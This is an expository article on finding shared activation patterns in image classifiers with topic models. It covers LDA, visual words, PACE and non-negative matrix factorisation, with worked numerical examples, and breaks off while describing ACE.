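# Unsupervised discovery of shared visual patterns in neural network activations

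## Activations, topic models and concepts

An image classifier is a neural network that takes in a picture and outputs a score for each class on a fixed list, such as "zebra" or "ambulance". The network has layers of simple units between the pixels and the scores, and each unit outputs a number for each picture, called its activation. Unsupervised pattern discovery is a way to study a trained network. An algorithm searches one layer's activations across many images for combinations that recur in different images, and often in different classes, without being told what to look for. The idea comes from text analysis, where topic models find recurring themes in unlabelled documents.

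In *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019) introduced a method that finds topics common to all the classes, whereas many other methods search one class at a time. Behzadi-Khormouji and Oramas (2023) named it "topic-based interpretation" in *FICNN*, a survey of ways to interpret image networks. Its weakness, they point out, is that the topics may not mean anything to a person.

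The usual alternative to unsupervised discovery starts from properties that people have already marked in a set of images. Some methods require marks on individual pixels, which is expensive. Worse, people must choose the properties in advance and may leave out whatever the network relies on. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) reports that many decisions of current vision models rest on a mix of relevant and spurious properties, with a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, judging which were relevant. But the study used a preset vocabulary, so it could detect only the spurious properties it included. Yeh and colleagues add that properties suggested by people may carry confirmation bias. Topic methods are better suited to cases where nobody knows the themes in advance. Girrbach and Akata (2026) argue this for one recent family of them in *Sparse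 Autoencoders are Topic Models*.

### A layer as a grid of patch vectors

VGG-16, introduced in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014), is a convenient example because it is old and simple. It passes a 224×224 colour picture through 13 convolutional layers. Each layer slides a set of small filters over its input. A filter is a block of weights covering 3×3 positions, and it outputs one number at each place it stops. The number is large where the input fits the weights and zero where it fits badly, because the network replaces negative results with zero. The grid of numbers from one filter is called a channel.

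Five pooling steps each keep only the largest number in every 2×2 block, which halves the sides of the grid from 224 to 112, 56, 28, 14 and finally 7. The number of channels rises from 64 to 512, so the convolutional part ends in a block of 7×7×512 = 25,088 numbers. Three further layers use these numbers to compute 1,000 class scores.

That block can be divided by channel into 512 small maps, each recording where in the picture one filter responded. It can also be divided by position into 49 lists of 512 numbers, called patch vectors, each recording how strongly all the filters responded at one place. Yeh and colleagues divide the layer by position, as do most of the methods that look for topics in activations, because a patch vector ties a pattern of activations to a part of the image that a person can look at.

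How large a part? The receptive field of a unit is the region of the input that can affect its value. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive its width from the filter width k and the step size s of each layer:

r = 1 + Σₗ (kₗ − 1) · s₁s₂…sₗ₋₁

Each layer widens the window by its filter width minus one, multiplied by the total downsampling before it. In VGG-16, the convolutional layers add 180 pixels and the pooling layers add 31 to the starting pixel, for a total of 212. The windows of neighbouring positions are 32 pixels apart, so they share about 85% of their width. The middle position's window covers nearly the whole picture, while a corner position's window extends 90 pixels past the edge. (Yeh and colleagues give a window of 164 pixels and steps of 16, but steps of 16 across 224 pixels would make a 14×14 grid.) In later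 networks, the window is often larger than the picture. In ResNet-50, it is 483 pixels wide.

"Patch" is therefore a loose term, though less loose than these figures suggest. In *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) measured how much a unit's output changes when a single input pixel changes slightly. Pixels near the centre of the window have many paths to the unit and pixels at the edge have very few, so influence falls off from the centre roughly as a bell curve. In a plain stack of n convolutional layers, the full window grows in proportion to n, but the part with substantial influence grows only with the square root of n. A patch vector mostly describes the area around its own position, with a faint contribution from much further out. When a paper illustrates a topic with square crops, the edges of the crops are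 a drawing convention and don't mark a sharp limit to what the vectors describe.

In a vision transformer, the vectors called tokens can serve as patch vectors at any layer. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, cut an image of height H and width W into HW/P² squares of P×P pixels and turn each square into a token, whose length stays the same through all the layers. With 16-pixel squares, a 224×224 image yields 196 tokens, each of 768 numbers in the smallest version of the model, plus one extra token for classification. Self-attention, the operation that mixes the tokens, works across the whole image in every layer, so what a token reflects is not limited to a fixed window. In a hybrid version, Dosovitskiy and colleagues used the positions of a convolutional layer's grid as the input squares, so the input tokens are linear projections of the patch vectors.

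### Latent Dirichlet allocation

The simplest topic model for text is latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), from Blei, Ng and Jordan (2003), in *Latent Dirichlet Allocation*. It treats a document as a bag of words, in which counts matter and order does not. A topic is a probability distribution over the vocabulary: a genetics topic gives high probability to "gene" and "dna" and next to none to "treaty". The analyst fixes the number of topics, k, beforehand. LDA then assumes that every document came about by an imaginary random procedure:

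1. Draw the document's topic mixture θ from a Dirichlet distribution. The mixture is a list of k weights, one per topic, none negative and all adding up to one.
2. For each word position n, draw a topic zₙ according to the weights in θ.
3. Draw the word wₙ from the distribution that belongs to topic zₙ.

The Dirichlet distribution is a standard way of drawing such lists of weights. Its density is proportional to θ₁^(α₁−1) · … · θₖ^(αₖ−1). With every α equal to 1 all mixtures are equally likely, and with smaller values most documents lean on a few topics. If β stands for the table of word probabilities in all the topics, the probability of a mixture, its topic draws and the resulting words together is

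p(θ, z, w | α, β) = p(θ | α) · ∏ₙ p(zₙ | θ) p(wₙ | zₙ, β)

All documents share the same k topics, and only the mixture differs. Because step 2 repeats for every word, a document can combine several topics, whereas ordinary clustering would assign it to just one.

Take a vocabulary of four words, two topics, and a 40-word document with the mixture (0.75, 0.25).

| Word | Topic A | Topic B | Expected share | Expected count |
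|---|---|---|---|---|
| wing | 0.5 | 0 | 0.375 | 15 |
| feather | 0.5 | 0 | 0.375 | 15 |
| wheel | 0 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 5 |
| engine | 0 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 5 |

The expected share of "wing" is 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0, and the other rows are calculated the same way. Girrbach and Akata write the shares in matrix form as βᵀθ, and multiplying them by 40 gives the expected counts. The counts in an actual document would vary around these values. The number of words from topic A has a standard deviation of about 2.7, so a count from 27 to 33 would not be unusual.

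In practice, we observe only the words and have to infer the topics. *Probabilistic topic models* (Blei, 2012) describes this inference as reversing the generative procedure to find the hidden topics and mixtures that probably produced the documents. If the two topics above are already known, the counts 15, 15, 5, 5 imply a mixture of 30/40 and 10/40. That document alone can't identify unknown topics, however, because a single topic with probabilities (0.375, 0.375, 0.125, 0.125) would explain it equally well. Topics have to be inferred from how words co-occur across a collection. For example, a second document with counts 5, 5, 15, 15 would show that "wing" and "feather" rise and fall together.

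Computing the exact answer is infeasible for any real collection because it requires summing over every way of assigning words to topics. Forty words and two topics already allow about 1.1 trillion assignments. Software therefore approximates the answer, either by sampling plausible assignments or by searching a simpler family of distributions for the closest match. These approximations work well enough. Blei fitted 100 topics to 17,000 articles from the journal *Science*, and an article on how few genes an organism needs was modelled as a mixture of a handful of them. The most likely words in those topics were recognisably about genetics, evolution and computing, although the algorithm had no information about these subjects.

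To apply a topic model to images, one can treat each image as a document and its patch vectors as words. In 2012 Blei listed images among the data to which people had already applied topic models. But a word comes from a finite vocabulary and can occur 15 times, while a patch vector is a list of 512 continuous values that will hardly ever occur twice, so one must either convert the patch vectors into countable items or change the model. Blei also remarks that the name "topic model" came after the fact. The distributions that LDA finds look like topics because of the way people use words, combined with the model's assumptions, and LDA might not find similarly coherent patterns in the activations of a vision network.

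### Recurrence, use and meaning

Papers in this field tend to treat three questions as one: whether a pattern recurs, whether the network uses it, and whether people can name it.

A fit shows that patterns recur when a modest number of topics accounts for a great many patch vectors. This is a statistical result and need not involve the network's decisions. Photographs are full of sky, grass and straight edges, so one would expect a fit to find recurring patterns even in a network with random weights. Explaining the network therefore requires more than showing recurrence. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) cites a finding by Adebayo and colleagues that an explanation method explains nothing about a model if its output stays the same after the model's weights are randomised.

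Testing whether the network uses a pattern requires changing its activations. *FACE* (2025) describes two such tests. One removes topics from a layer's activations, starting with the most important, then runs the remaining layers and records how far accuracy drops. The other starts from a blank layer, adds the topics back and records how fast accuracy recovers. These tests give stronger evidence than recurrence does, but the edited activations may be unlike any the later layers received in training, which can cause part of the drop in accuracy. Yeh and colleagues evaluate a whole set of topics at once by measuring how much of the network's accuracy the topic scores alone can recover, which they call completeness.

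Such tests aim to measure faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects what the network computes. Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, the degree to which an explanation convinces people, and hold that faithfulness comes in degrees. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* adopts their distinction. The two are easy to confuse because a convincing explanation feels correct. Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FaCT*, warn that concept-based explanations of already trained networks are not always faithful. Such methods also often assume that the patterns in a network belong to single classes, cover small areas or match human expectations, none of which has to be true.

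Naming a pattern depends on people and has several stages. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (2019) lists coherency and meaningfulness as separate requirements. Coherency means that the examples of a pattern look alike and differ from the examples of other patterns. Meaningfulness includes different people attaching similar meanings to the pattern. A set of image crops can be coherent even if nobody has a word for what they share. The paper also lists importance to the prediction, which concerns a pattern's use rather than its naming.

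A pattern may recur across images, be easy for people to name, or be used by the network, in any combination. Sky recurs in pictures of birds and is easy to name, but a network that distinguishes sparrows from finches may not use it. Yeh and colleagues consider the opposite case, in which a set of topics has very high completeness but makes no cohesive sense to people. They suggest that the network may then be basing its decisions on something hard to explain. This second case is more interesting for anyone who wants to know how the network works, and a method that kept only nameable patterns would discard such topics.

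### "Topic" and "concept"

The word "concept" adds to the confusion because its definition varies from paper to paper, according to the survey *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* (2024). The most common definition is a notion that people can describe in natural language, such as "ear" or "fluffy". Another is a high-level feature that people can interpret and that matters to the model's decision, which makes interpretability and relevance true by definition. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) defines a concept more broadly, as any function that gives each input a value between 0 and 1. In this framework, concepts are discovered without annotations, and users name them afterwards by looking at example images. The "discovered concepts" in a paper may therefore be patterns that nobody has named yet.

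A topic is a pattern of activations that a method finds without labels, whether or not anyone can tell what it shows. An image's topic mixture is the set of weights for how much of each topic it contains. A concept is a property that people recognise and can name, such as "striped" or "beak". Some topics turn out to match concepts, but showing that they do requires separate evidence. The word "topic" suits a pattern that may have no name because Blei and colleagues chose it for the intuitions it brings from text, and said in a footnote that they made no claims about topics beyond their usefulness in representing probabilities over sets of words.

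## Treating an image's activations as a document

LDA needs a table of counts, with a row for each document and a column for each word. Text is already almost in this form. With images, the analyst has to decide what counts as a word, which words make up a document and how to count them, and these choices limit which topics LDA can find.

### Visual words

Computer vision researchers were treating images as documents before deep networks became common. Video Google, a retrieval system, turned descriptions of small image regions into "visual words" and indexed them as a search engine indexes text. *REDI* (2026), a paper on compressing vision transformers, starts its short history of the idea with this system.

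Larlus and Jurie (2009), in *Latent mixture vocabularies for object categorization and segmentation*, describe the usual way to turn an image into a list of word counts. Software samples patches from the training images and computes a descriptor for each one with a fixed formula, most often SIFT, which yields 128 numbers based on edges and corners. The k-means algorithm sorts these descriptors into a chosen number of clusters, and the centre of each cluster becomes a word. Each patch in a new image then counts as one occurrence of the word nearest to its descriptor.

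Text methods can then run unchanged. *Discovering object categories in image collections* (Sivic, Russell and colleagues, 2005) used LDA and probabilistic latent semantic analysis (pLSA) to look for object categories in unlabelled images. pLSA is an older model that has the same topics and mixtures but no Dirichlet distribution over the mixtures. Later that year, *Discovering Objects and Their Location in Images*, by the same group, reported that the approach transferred from text to images for a small set of objects. *Scene Classification Using a Hybrid Generative/Discriminative Approach* (Bosch, Zisserman and Muñoz) fed the pLSA topic mixtures to a classifier that distinguished scenes such as coast, forest and city.

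The topics did not always match objects. When Larlus and Jurie fitted their own model to cluttered images with small objects, the topics matched the object classes only after they labeled a few images. This is unsurprising, since most patches in such images show background.

### From descriptors to activations

A topic can only capture what its words capture, and hand-made descriptors capture little beyond local texture and simple shapes. Flaspohler, Roy and Girdhar (2017), in *Feature discovery and visualization of robot mission data using convolutional autoencoders*, replaced these descriptors with activations from a network trained to compress and rebuild photographs of the seafloor. For each photograph, the network's narrowest layer produced 625 vectors of five numbers, one for each patch in a 25×25 grid. They used k-means to turn these vectors into words for a topic model. On a mission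 of 1,117 photographs, they compared the topics with hand-made terrain labels using normalised mutual information, which is 0 for unrelated labellings and 1 for fully dependent ones. The score was 0.535 with activations and 0.185 with standard descriptors. They chose the model's settings to maximise this score, so both figures are probably too high, but the gap is large.

Flaspohler and colleagues wanted to summarise photographs, whereas Kolouri, Martin and Hoffmann, in *Explaining Distributed Neural Activations via Unsupervised Learning*, used similar counts to explain a classifier, VGG-19. They located the regions where its last convolutional layer responded, averaged every channel over each region at five depths of the network, and clustered the resulting lists of 1,472 numbers. Some clusters grouped car wheels, construction cranes or hats, which nobody had marked in the images. They call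 the cluster counts for an image a "bag of neural activations". Adding these counts to the network's own final features cut classification error by 42.5% on average. This suggests that the counts contain information the network's last layers had not been using, which is a problem for using them to explain the classifier.

### LDA on the activations of VGG-16

*Categorical Mixture Models on VGGNet activations* (Billings, 2017), a student project for a course at Cambridge, made the most literal use of the analogy. Billings ran VGG-16, trained on ImageNet, a large photo collection labelled with 1,000 object classes, on 16,384 restaurant photos from the review site Yelp. Billings treated each photo as a document and each unit in the top convolutional layer as a word, which counted as present if its activation exceeded 100. Billings then used LDA to fit four topics, and consulted Yelp's own photo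 labels only afterwards to see what each topic had gathered.

| Topic, with Billings's name for it | Food | Menu | Inside | Drink | Outside | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (food) | 5,095 | 1 | 40 | 2 | 9 | 5,147 |
| 1 (drink and others) | 1,703 | 6 | 328 | 552 | 108 | 2,697 |
| 2 (food 2) | 3,122 | 45 | 137 | 1 | 17 | 3,322 |
| 3 (restaurant) | 90 | 34 | 3,545 | 11 | 1,538 | 5,218 |

Topic 0 is 99% food. Topic 3 mixes 3,545 "inside" photos with 1,538 "outside" ones, so this distinction, though obvious to Yelp's users, made little difference to the fit. Topic 1 contains nearly all the drink photos, but three times as many food photos. Giving every photo the most common label in its topic would be right 82% of the time, compared with 61% for calling every photo "food". The topics therefore do track the labels, though less closely than the first row suggests. The table also places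 each photo under a single topic, so it doesn't show how photos mix topics.

The result depended heavily on the threshold. A value of 100 gave distinct topics, while 50 and 10 gave vaguer ones. At 0 the topics were unusable, and even their top words had weights close to zero. Billings doesn't explain this, but a likely reason is that a threshold of 0 admits every unit that responds at all. Units that are active in most photos would then obscure the informative ones, as words like "the" and "of" can in text.

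Billings also found it difficult to say how the two food topics differed without looking at sample photos. No threshold could solve this problem, because the top "words" of each topic were index numbers of units rather than the readable words of a text topic.

In a second run, Billings therefore used the network's ten highest-scoring object labels for each photo as its words, and fitted five topics.

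| Topic | Food | Menu | Inside | Drink | Outside | Some of the top words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (restaurant) | 33 | 3 | 3,173 | 4 | 1,089 | restaurant, bakery, dining table, barbershop |
| 1 (food in bowls) | 1,345 | 1 | 67 | 40 | 8 | hotpot, soup bowl, wooden spoon, ladle |
| 2 (dessert) | 3,582 | 17 | 108 | 158 | 5 | ice cream, chocolate sauce, trifle, hotdog |
| 3 (meals) | 4,395 | 0 | 12 | 5 | 3 | plate, guacamole, burrito, carbonara |
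| 4 (drinks) | 655 | 65 | 690 | 359 | 567 | wine bottle, beer glass, goblet, palace |

The dessert topic is the most interesting because it cuts across Yelp's labels. It includes 158 photos labelled "drink", and the ones that Billings looked at resembled desserts. It is also noisy, with "hotdog" among its top ten words. By the most-common-label measure, the second run scores about 80%, slightly below the first despite having an extra topic. Its topics are easier to read, but only because the researchers behind ImageNet had chosen the 1,000 words in advance. The topics also describe which of the network's answers tend to occur together, not the patterns inside its layers.

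Readable labels can also mislead. Zhen, Birla and colleagues (2017), in *A Hybrid Supervised-unsupervised Method on Image Topic Visualization with Convolutional Neural Network*, ran LDA on the labels that an older network, AlexNet, scored above a threshold. On photos from a wearable camera, the topics grouped similar scenes, but their labels often made poor captions. In a test on 400 images from four categories, two of the categories, frisbees and cows, had no ImageNet label, and their topics drew on related labels such as "French bulldog" and "lawn mower". Zhen and colleagues report that 84% of images agreed with the dominant topic of their category, against 18.75% for AlexNet's labels alone. The 84% counts an image as agreeing if the dominant topic is among its top three. Counting only the top topic, as was done for the labels, gives 58%, still about three times the figure for AlexNet's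 labels.

Billings calls much of the interpretation speculative. The project did not compare the results with those from an untrained network or simple colour statistics, either of which might also separate plates of food from dining rooms. Billings also did not edit any activations, so the experiments examine whether topics recur and can be named, but do not show whether VGG-16 uses them.

### Where the analogy with words breaks down

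**Activations are continuous.** A unit can respond weakly or strongly, whereas a word is either present or absent. Clustering and thresholding can convert activations into words, but the data do not determine which clusters or threshold to use. Korshunova, Xiong and colleagues note in *Discriminative Topic Modeling with Logistic LDA* that there is no principled way to choose between methods of turning patches into code words. Rematas, Fritz and Tuytelaars add in *Kernel Density Topic Models* that the right vocabulary size is unknown, that k-means results depend on a random starting point, and that assigning each patch to the nearest word discards useful detail.

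Rematas and colleagues work directly with descriptors instead of visual words. In their model, a patch probably belongs to a topic if its descriptor is close to those already assigned to that topic. They tested it on 400 photos of faces, motorbikes, aeroplanes and cars, fitting four topics and comparing them with the four classes. With SIFT descriptors, accuracy was between 93.5% and 97.5% across all the settings they tried. Ordinary LDA averaged 93.3% with 1,000 visual words but 80.9% with 3,000, where results varied by about 11 points between runs. Four such distinct classes are an easy test, but LDA's sensitivity to vocabulary size is a reason for caution about clustering descriptors into words.

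Larlus and Jurie keep the words but make each one a Gaussian, a bell-shaped cloud of descriptors. The model learns each Gaussian's position and spread together with the topics. Another option is to train a neural network to output topic probabilities directly, which removes the need to model what a topic's items look like. Korshunova and colleagues do this for whole items, such as the images in a group. Pandey and Dukkipati (2017), in *Discriminative Neural Topic Models*, do it for the parts of a single image, treating an 8×8 grid of network outputs as 64 words of 100 continuous numbers each. They fitted 100 topics to small photos from ten classes, and on average 49.3% of a topic's 100 most probable images belonged to the most common class among them. However, their network learns its features from the topic model's objective, so the method can't explain an existing classifier.

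If one does want counts, a separate threshold for each unit is better than Billings's single value of 100, since units differ in how strongly they usually respond. Zheng, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2025), in *Model Directions, Not Words*, do this for a language model. Their words are the features of a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rebuilds activations from a few active entries of a large learned dictionary. The count of feature i in a document is

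cᵢ = number of tokens j at which αᵢ(j) > qᵢ

where αᵢ(j) is the feature's activation at token j and qᵢ is the 80th percentile of that feature's own non-zero activations. They also point out a mismatch that applies to Billings's set-up. LDA can draw the same word any number of times, whereas a feature can be active at most once per token. (A unit in Billings's photos can be active at most once per photo.) One of their models therefore replaces LDA's distribution of counts with a binomial, which respects the limit. Across eight text collections, each with two ways of presenting the topics, a language model acting as judge ranked one of the feature-based models first in 14 of 16 comparisons. Blei, who co-invented LDA, is among the authors, so this is a serious modern descendant of the method, but the evidence comes entirely from text.

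Unlike an English word, a channel has no agreed meaning before a topic model runs. Larlus and Jurie call a visual vocabulary "an artificial concept, not uniquely defined", and the same is true of the units of a layer. To learn better words, Han, Park and Seo (2026), in *Visual Words Meet BM25*, trained a sparse autoencoder on patch vectors from SigLIP2, a recent vision transformer. They obtained 18,432 visual words, of which exactly 16 are active in each patch. As in text, some words occur in nearly every image and many in only a few. The common ones tend to reflect backgrounds and ordinary textures.

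That resemblance makes a standard tool of text search available. Han and colleagues weight each word by its inverse document frequency,

IDF = ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5)/(n + 0.5))

where N is the number of images and n is the number that contain the word. In a collection of 10,000 images, a word found in 9,000 has a weight of 0.11 and a word found in 100 has a weight of 4.6. This deals with ubiquitous words more gracefully than a high threshold, which also removes weak responses from informative units. Han and colleagues go too far when they call their procedure mathematically equivalent to counting words. They add up activation strengths over the patches, so one strong response can equal eight weak ones. And a word-like distribution of frequencies is no evidence that each entry has a meaning. Zheng and colleagues had a language model filter out features that looked spurious or irrelevant before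 fitting any topics. Labelling the remaining features automatically brings difficulties of its own.

**A bag of words discards position.** In *An Image is Worth K Topics*, Piqueras, Segerberg and colleagues (2025) warn that visual words may make a protest, a parade and a concert look identical, because they share so many local elements. Earlier methods restored some of the layout. Sivic and colleagues added "doublets", words for pairs of nearby regions that occur together, and obtained cleaner outlines of objects. *Improvements on pLSA and their application to Google data* covers variants of pLSA in which a topic also has a preferred spatial arrangement. For motorbikes, this arrangement was diffuse but far from uniform. Piqueras and colleagues instead represent the whole image as one vector and model it as a weighted average of topic vectors. This retains information about composition but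 no longer assigns topics to particular regions.

The loss of position information is milder for deep activations than for SIFT, because a patch vector already reflects the arrangement of things within its large receptive field, but some loss remains. Han and colleagues tested how often the top search result showed the same class as the query, keeping only the 16 strongest words per image. On photos of textures, the words scored 75%, against 76% for SigLIP2's ordinary image vectors. On photos of 200 bird species, they scored 47% against 77%. The larger gap for birds is consistent with the loss of position, which should matter little for a texture and much more for a bird. But 16 words may also be too few to tell 200 species apart.

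Billings's version has the opposite problem because it treats every unit as a separate word. The same filter responding on the left and on the right of a photo therefore produces two unrelated words. This preserves position, but LDA has to learn from co-occurrence alone that a burger on the left and a burger on the right are the same kind of object.

**Neighbouring patches overlap.** LDA assumes that each word is drawn independently given the topic mixture. But in the last block of VGG-16, the receptive fields of adjacent patch vectors overlap heavily, so the vectors are partly computed from the same pixels. LDA will therefore underestimate the uncertainty in each image's mixture. If a topic accounts for 75% of an image's 49 patches, the standard error of that share would be about 6 percentage points if the patches were independent, but about 14 if they carried only as much information as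 nine independent patches.

Solutions to this problem are less developed. Flaspohler and colleagues make a topic's probability depend on the topics nearby in space and time, so neighbouring patches are expected to share topics. This models the dependence between patches but does not distinguish agreement caused by shared pixels from agreement caused by a large uniform object.

### A topic model for patch vectors

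*Probabilistic Conceptual Explainers* (Wang, Tan and Wang, 2024) introduces PACE, the strongest direct descendant of LDA for vision networks, which was built for vision transformers. PACE keeps LDA's structure but replaces the table of word probabilities with Gaussians, so it needs neither a threshold nor a separate clustering step. (Girrbach and Akata's continuous topic model for sparse autoencoders also drops discrete words.) As in LDA, the imaginary procedure first draws a topic mixture for the image and a topic for each patch. It then draws each patch vector from its topic's Gaussian, which has its own mean and spread. Finally, it draws the network's predicted class from a distribution that depends on the average of the patches' topics.

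A patch's count depends on how much attention it gets from the token that the transformer uses for classification. In an image of J patches, a patch with attention weight a counts as a·J patches. With 196 patches, a weight of 0.2 makes one patch count as about 39, while equal weights would make each count as one. The fit also includes a term that rewards similar topics for an image and an altered copy of it.

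Wang and colleagues first tried PACE on artificial images of coloured patches, where its four leading topics matched the four colours. They then fitted 100 topics on each of three collections of real photos and trained a linear classifier to predict the transformer's answer from the topic mixture alone. The classifier predicted that answer correctly for 80% of flower photos, 50% of cars and 56% of birds. The same test on saliency scores, an older kind of explanation that has no topics, gave 57%, 50% and 49%. CRAFT, a method based on matrix factorisation, scored 1% or less, no better than guessing among 100 to 200 classes, which suggests that the test was a poor fit for it.

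This is much better evidence than a match with Yelp labels because it concerns the network's own decisions. But the test is partly circular, because PACE uses the network's predicted class to infer an image's topics, even for test images. The linear classifier may therefore be partly recovering the class that PACE was given. A cleaner test would infer the mixture from the patch vectors alone, then use it to predict the network's class.

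## Patterns shared across classes and patterns found class by class

An analyst can fit topics to the images of all classes together, which gives one set of topics (a pooled fit), or separately to the images of each class of interest (a per-class fit). Billings pooled the restaurant photos, and Wang and colleagues pooled the bird images, but many methods that cluster or factorise activations work class by class. The choice affects whether the grass behind a rabbit and the grass behind a bobcat become one topic or two, and what a paper can mean by calling a pattern shared.

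### Four meanings of "shared"

Papers use the word for four different relations:

- One topic is active in images of several classes. To make this exact, one sets a minimum weight and a minimum proportion of images, such as a weight above 0.1 in at least 20% of a class's images, and requires two or more classes to pass.
- One topic affects the scores of several classes. Raising or lowering the topic in a layer's activations, with everything else fixed, then changes the network's output for two or more classes.
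- Separate per-class fits find matching topics. Each topic is a list of channel values, so one can compare two topics by cosine similarity. For lists without negative values, this is 1 if they are proportional and 0 if they have no active channel in common.
- Different networks contain matching topics. The channels of two networks do not correspond, so one has to compare how strongly each topic responds to the same images.

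The easiest kind of sharing to show is that a topic is active in several classes. It is also the weakest, since nearly every topic qualifies if the threshold is low enough. Readers told that a network "shares" a pattern between classes probably assume that the pattern affects the network's predictions for several classes. Showing that requires analyzing the network's later layers as well as the topics.

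Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) ran the largest study of matches between networks, *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*. They showed 22,248 photos from 1,854 object categories to 162 networks and extracted 50 topics from each network, pooling all the categories. They then paired the topics of every two networks one to one and scored each topic by how well it matched its partners, from about 0 for chance to 1 for a perfect match everywhere. The best topic scored 0.54, while repeated fits to the same network typically scored 0.84. Raters found 78% of the topics that recurred least uninterpretable, against 4% of those that recurred most. But recurrence had almost no correlation (0.01) with how much a topic contributed to rebuilding its own network's similarities between images, so topics peculiar to one network are just as much a part of how that network arranges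 images as shared topics are.

### Non-negative matrix factorisation

Mahner and colleagues used a variant of non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), which is also the most common way to find topics in patch vectors without turning them into words. Stack the patch vectors of all the chosen images into a matrix A, with one row per patch and one column per channel. A thousand images from the last block of VGG-16 give 49,000 rows and 512 columns. NMF looks for two smaller matrices such that

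A ≈ ZD, with no negative entries in Z or D

Each of the k rows of D is a topic, written as a list of channel values. Each row of Z contains the k weights used to approximate one patch vector as a weighted sum of the topics. The usual aim is to minimise ‖A − ZD‖², the sum of the squared differences between the entries of A and ZD.

The rule against negative numbers suits activations, which are never negative in networks like VGG-16. It also means that the method can only describe a patch by adding topics together. Principal component analysis (PCA), an older factorisation, allows negative numbers, so it may describe a patch as a large amount of one pattern minus some of another. This lets PCA fit the data more closely, but people find it harder to picture a negative amount of a pattern such as fur.

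Lee and Seung (2000), in *Algorithms for Non-negative Matrix Factorization*, gave a simple procedure. Start with random positive entries and alternate two updates:

Z ← Z ∘ (ADᵀ) / (ZDDᵀ)

D ← D ∘ (ZᵀA) / (ZᵀZD)

Here ∘ and the division line denote entry-by-entry multiplication and division. Both updates multiply each entry by a ratio whose numerator is computed from the data and whose denominator is computed from the current fit. An entry grows if its ratio is above one and shrinks if it is below. No entry can become negative, because every factor is a ratio of non-negative numbers.

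Suppose the topics are fixed at (0, 2, 1) and (3, 0, 1), the patch vector is (0, 2, 1), and both weights start at 1. The current fit is (3, 2, 2), with a squared error of 10. The ratios are 5/6 and 1/11, so one update changes the weights to 0.83 and 0.09 and reduces the error to 0.19. Further updates approach the exact weights, 1 and 0. Lee and Seung proved that an update never increases the error, but the updates are not guaranteed to reach the best possible fit, and different random starts may give different results.

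They gave a second pair of updates for another measure of error, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which penalises a given error more where the fitted value is small. This version connects NMF to topic models. *Relation between PLSA and NMF and implications* (2005) shows that pLSA, the model that is LDA without a Dirichlet distribution, solves the NMF problem with KL divergence. To see why, scale A so that its entries add up to one. pLSA models each entry as

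P(i, j) = Σₖ P(k) P(i | k) P(j | k)

where i is a document, j a word and k a topic. Put P(k)P(i | k) in Z and P(j | k) in D, and this is a product ZD with no negative entries. Choosing the probabilities that make the data most likely is the same as minimising the KL divergence between A and ZD.

With activations, the "counts" are channel values, which need not be whole numbers. If each topic's channel values add up to one, summing an image's rows of Z and dividing the result by its total gives the image's topic mixture. The methods below minimise squared error, so they are closely related to pLSA but not identical to it.

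### Grass, a rabbit and a bobcat

A three-channel layer is enough to show what pooling changes. Suppose grass always produces the patch vector (0, 2, 1), a rabbit's head (3, 0, 1) and a bobcat's head (1, 0, 4). Each photo has one grass patch and one head patch, and there are as many rabbit photos as bobcat photos.

| Images in the fit | Number of topics | Topics | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
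| Rabbits | 2 | (0, 2, 1), (3, 0, 1) | 0 |
| Bobcats | 2 | (0, 2, 1), (1, 0, 4) | 0 |
| Both | 3 | (0, 2, 1), (3, 0, 1), (1, 0, 4) | 0 |
| Both | 3 | (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) | 0 |
| Both | 2 | about (0, 2, 1.1), (2, 0, 2.9) | 5.5 |

Each per-class fit has only one exact solution, apart from rescaling, such as doubling a topic and halving its weights. Two topics that rebuild both rabbit-photo vectors exactly must be combinations of those vectors, a·(0, 2, 1) + b·(3, 0, 1) = (3b, 2a, a + b). Neither a nor b can be negative, because one of the first two channels would then be negative too. Every candidate topic therefore lies between grass and rabbit head, and the only pair that can rebuild both vectors is grass and rabbit head themselves. The same argument applies to the bobcats, so the two fits together return four topics, two of which are grass.

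A pooled fit with three topics can find grass as a single topic. But using each of the three channels as a topic gives the same squared error, with grass made of two parts of the second channel and one part of the third. A preference for few topics per patch would favor the first, more readable answer, because it needs one topic per patch and the single channels need two. This example is extreme because it has as many topics as channels. Real layers have hundreds or thousands of channels and a fit usually has far fewer topics, which rules out the single-channel solution but not every kind of ambiguity.

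A pooled fit with two topics can't reproduce all three vectors exactly, because no two topics can add up to all three. The best fit keeps grass almost intact and uses one blended head for both animals. It rebuilds the rabbit's head as (1.4, 0, 2.1) and the bobcat's as (2.1, 0.4, 3.3), so the difference between them mostly disappears. This result depends on grass making up half of the patches. If the three kinds of patch were equally common, the best fit would keep the rabbit's head and rebuild grass as roughly (0, 0.2, 1.3), which barely resembles grass. The mix of images the analyst supplies therefore helps determine which patterns the fit preserves.

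One could instead fit each class separately and then merge duplicate topics. This is easy here because the two grass topics have a cosine similarity of 1 and the two head topics only 0.54. But grass varies in real images. If the bobcats stood in drier grass with the vector (0, 2, 2), the similarity between the grass topics would be 0.949, and a cut-off of 0.95 would not merge them.

### ACE, ICE and CRAFT

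The three best-known methods for finding topics in a classifier all usually run one class at a time.

*Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* introduced ACE, which clusters pieces of images rather than vectors from a grid of activations. ACE takes about 50 photos of a class and divides each one into regions of similar colour and texture three times, into 15, 50 and 80 segments. The three sizes are meant to capture whole objects, parts and textures. ACE enlarges each segment to the network's input size and records its activations at one late layer. It then groups the activations by k-means and discards segments far from the centre of their cluster.

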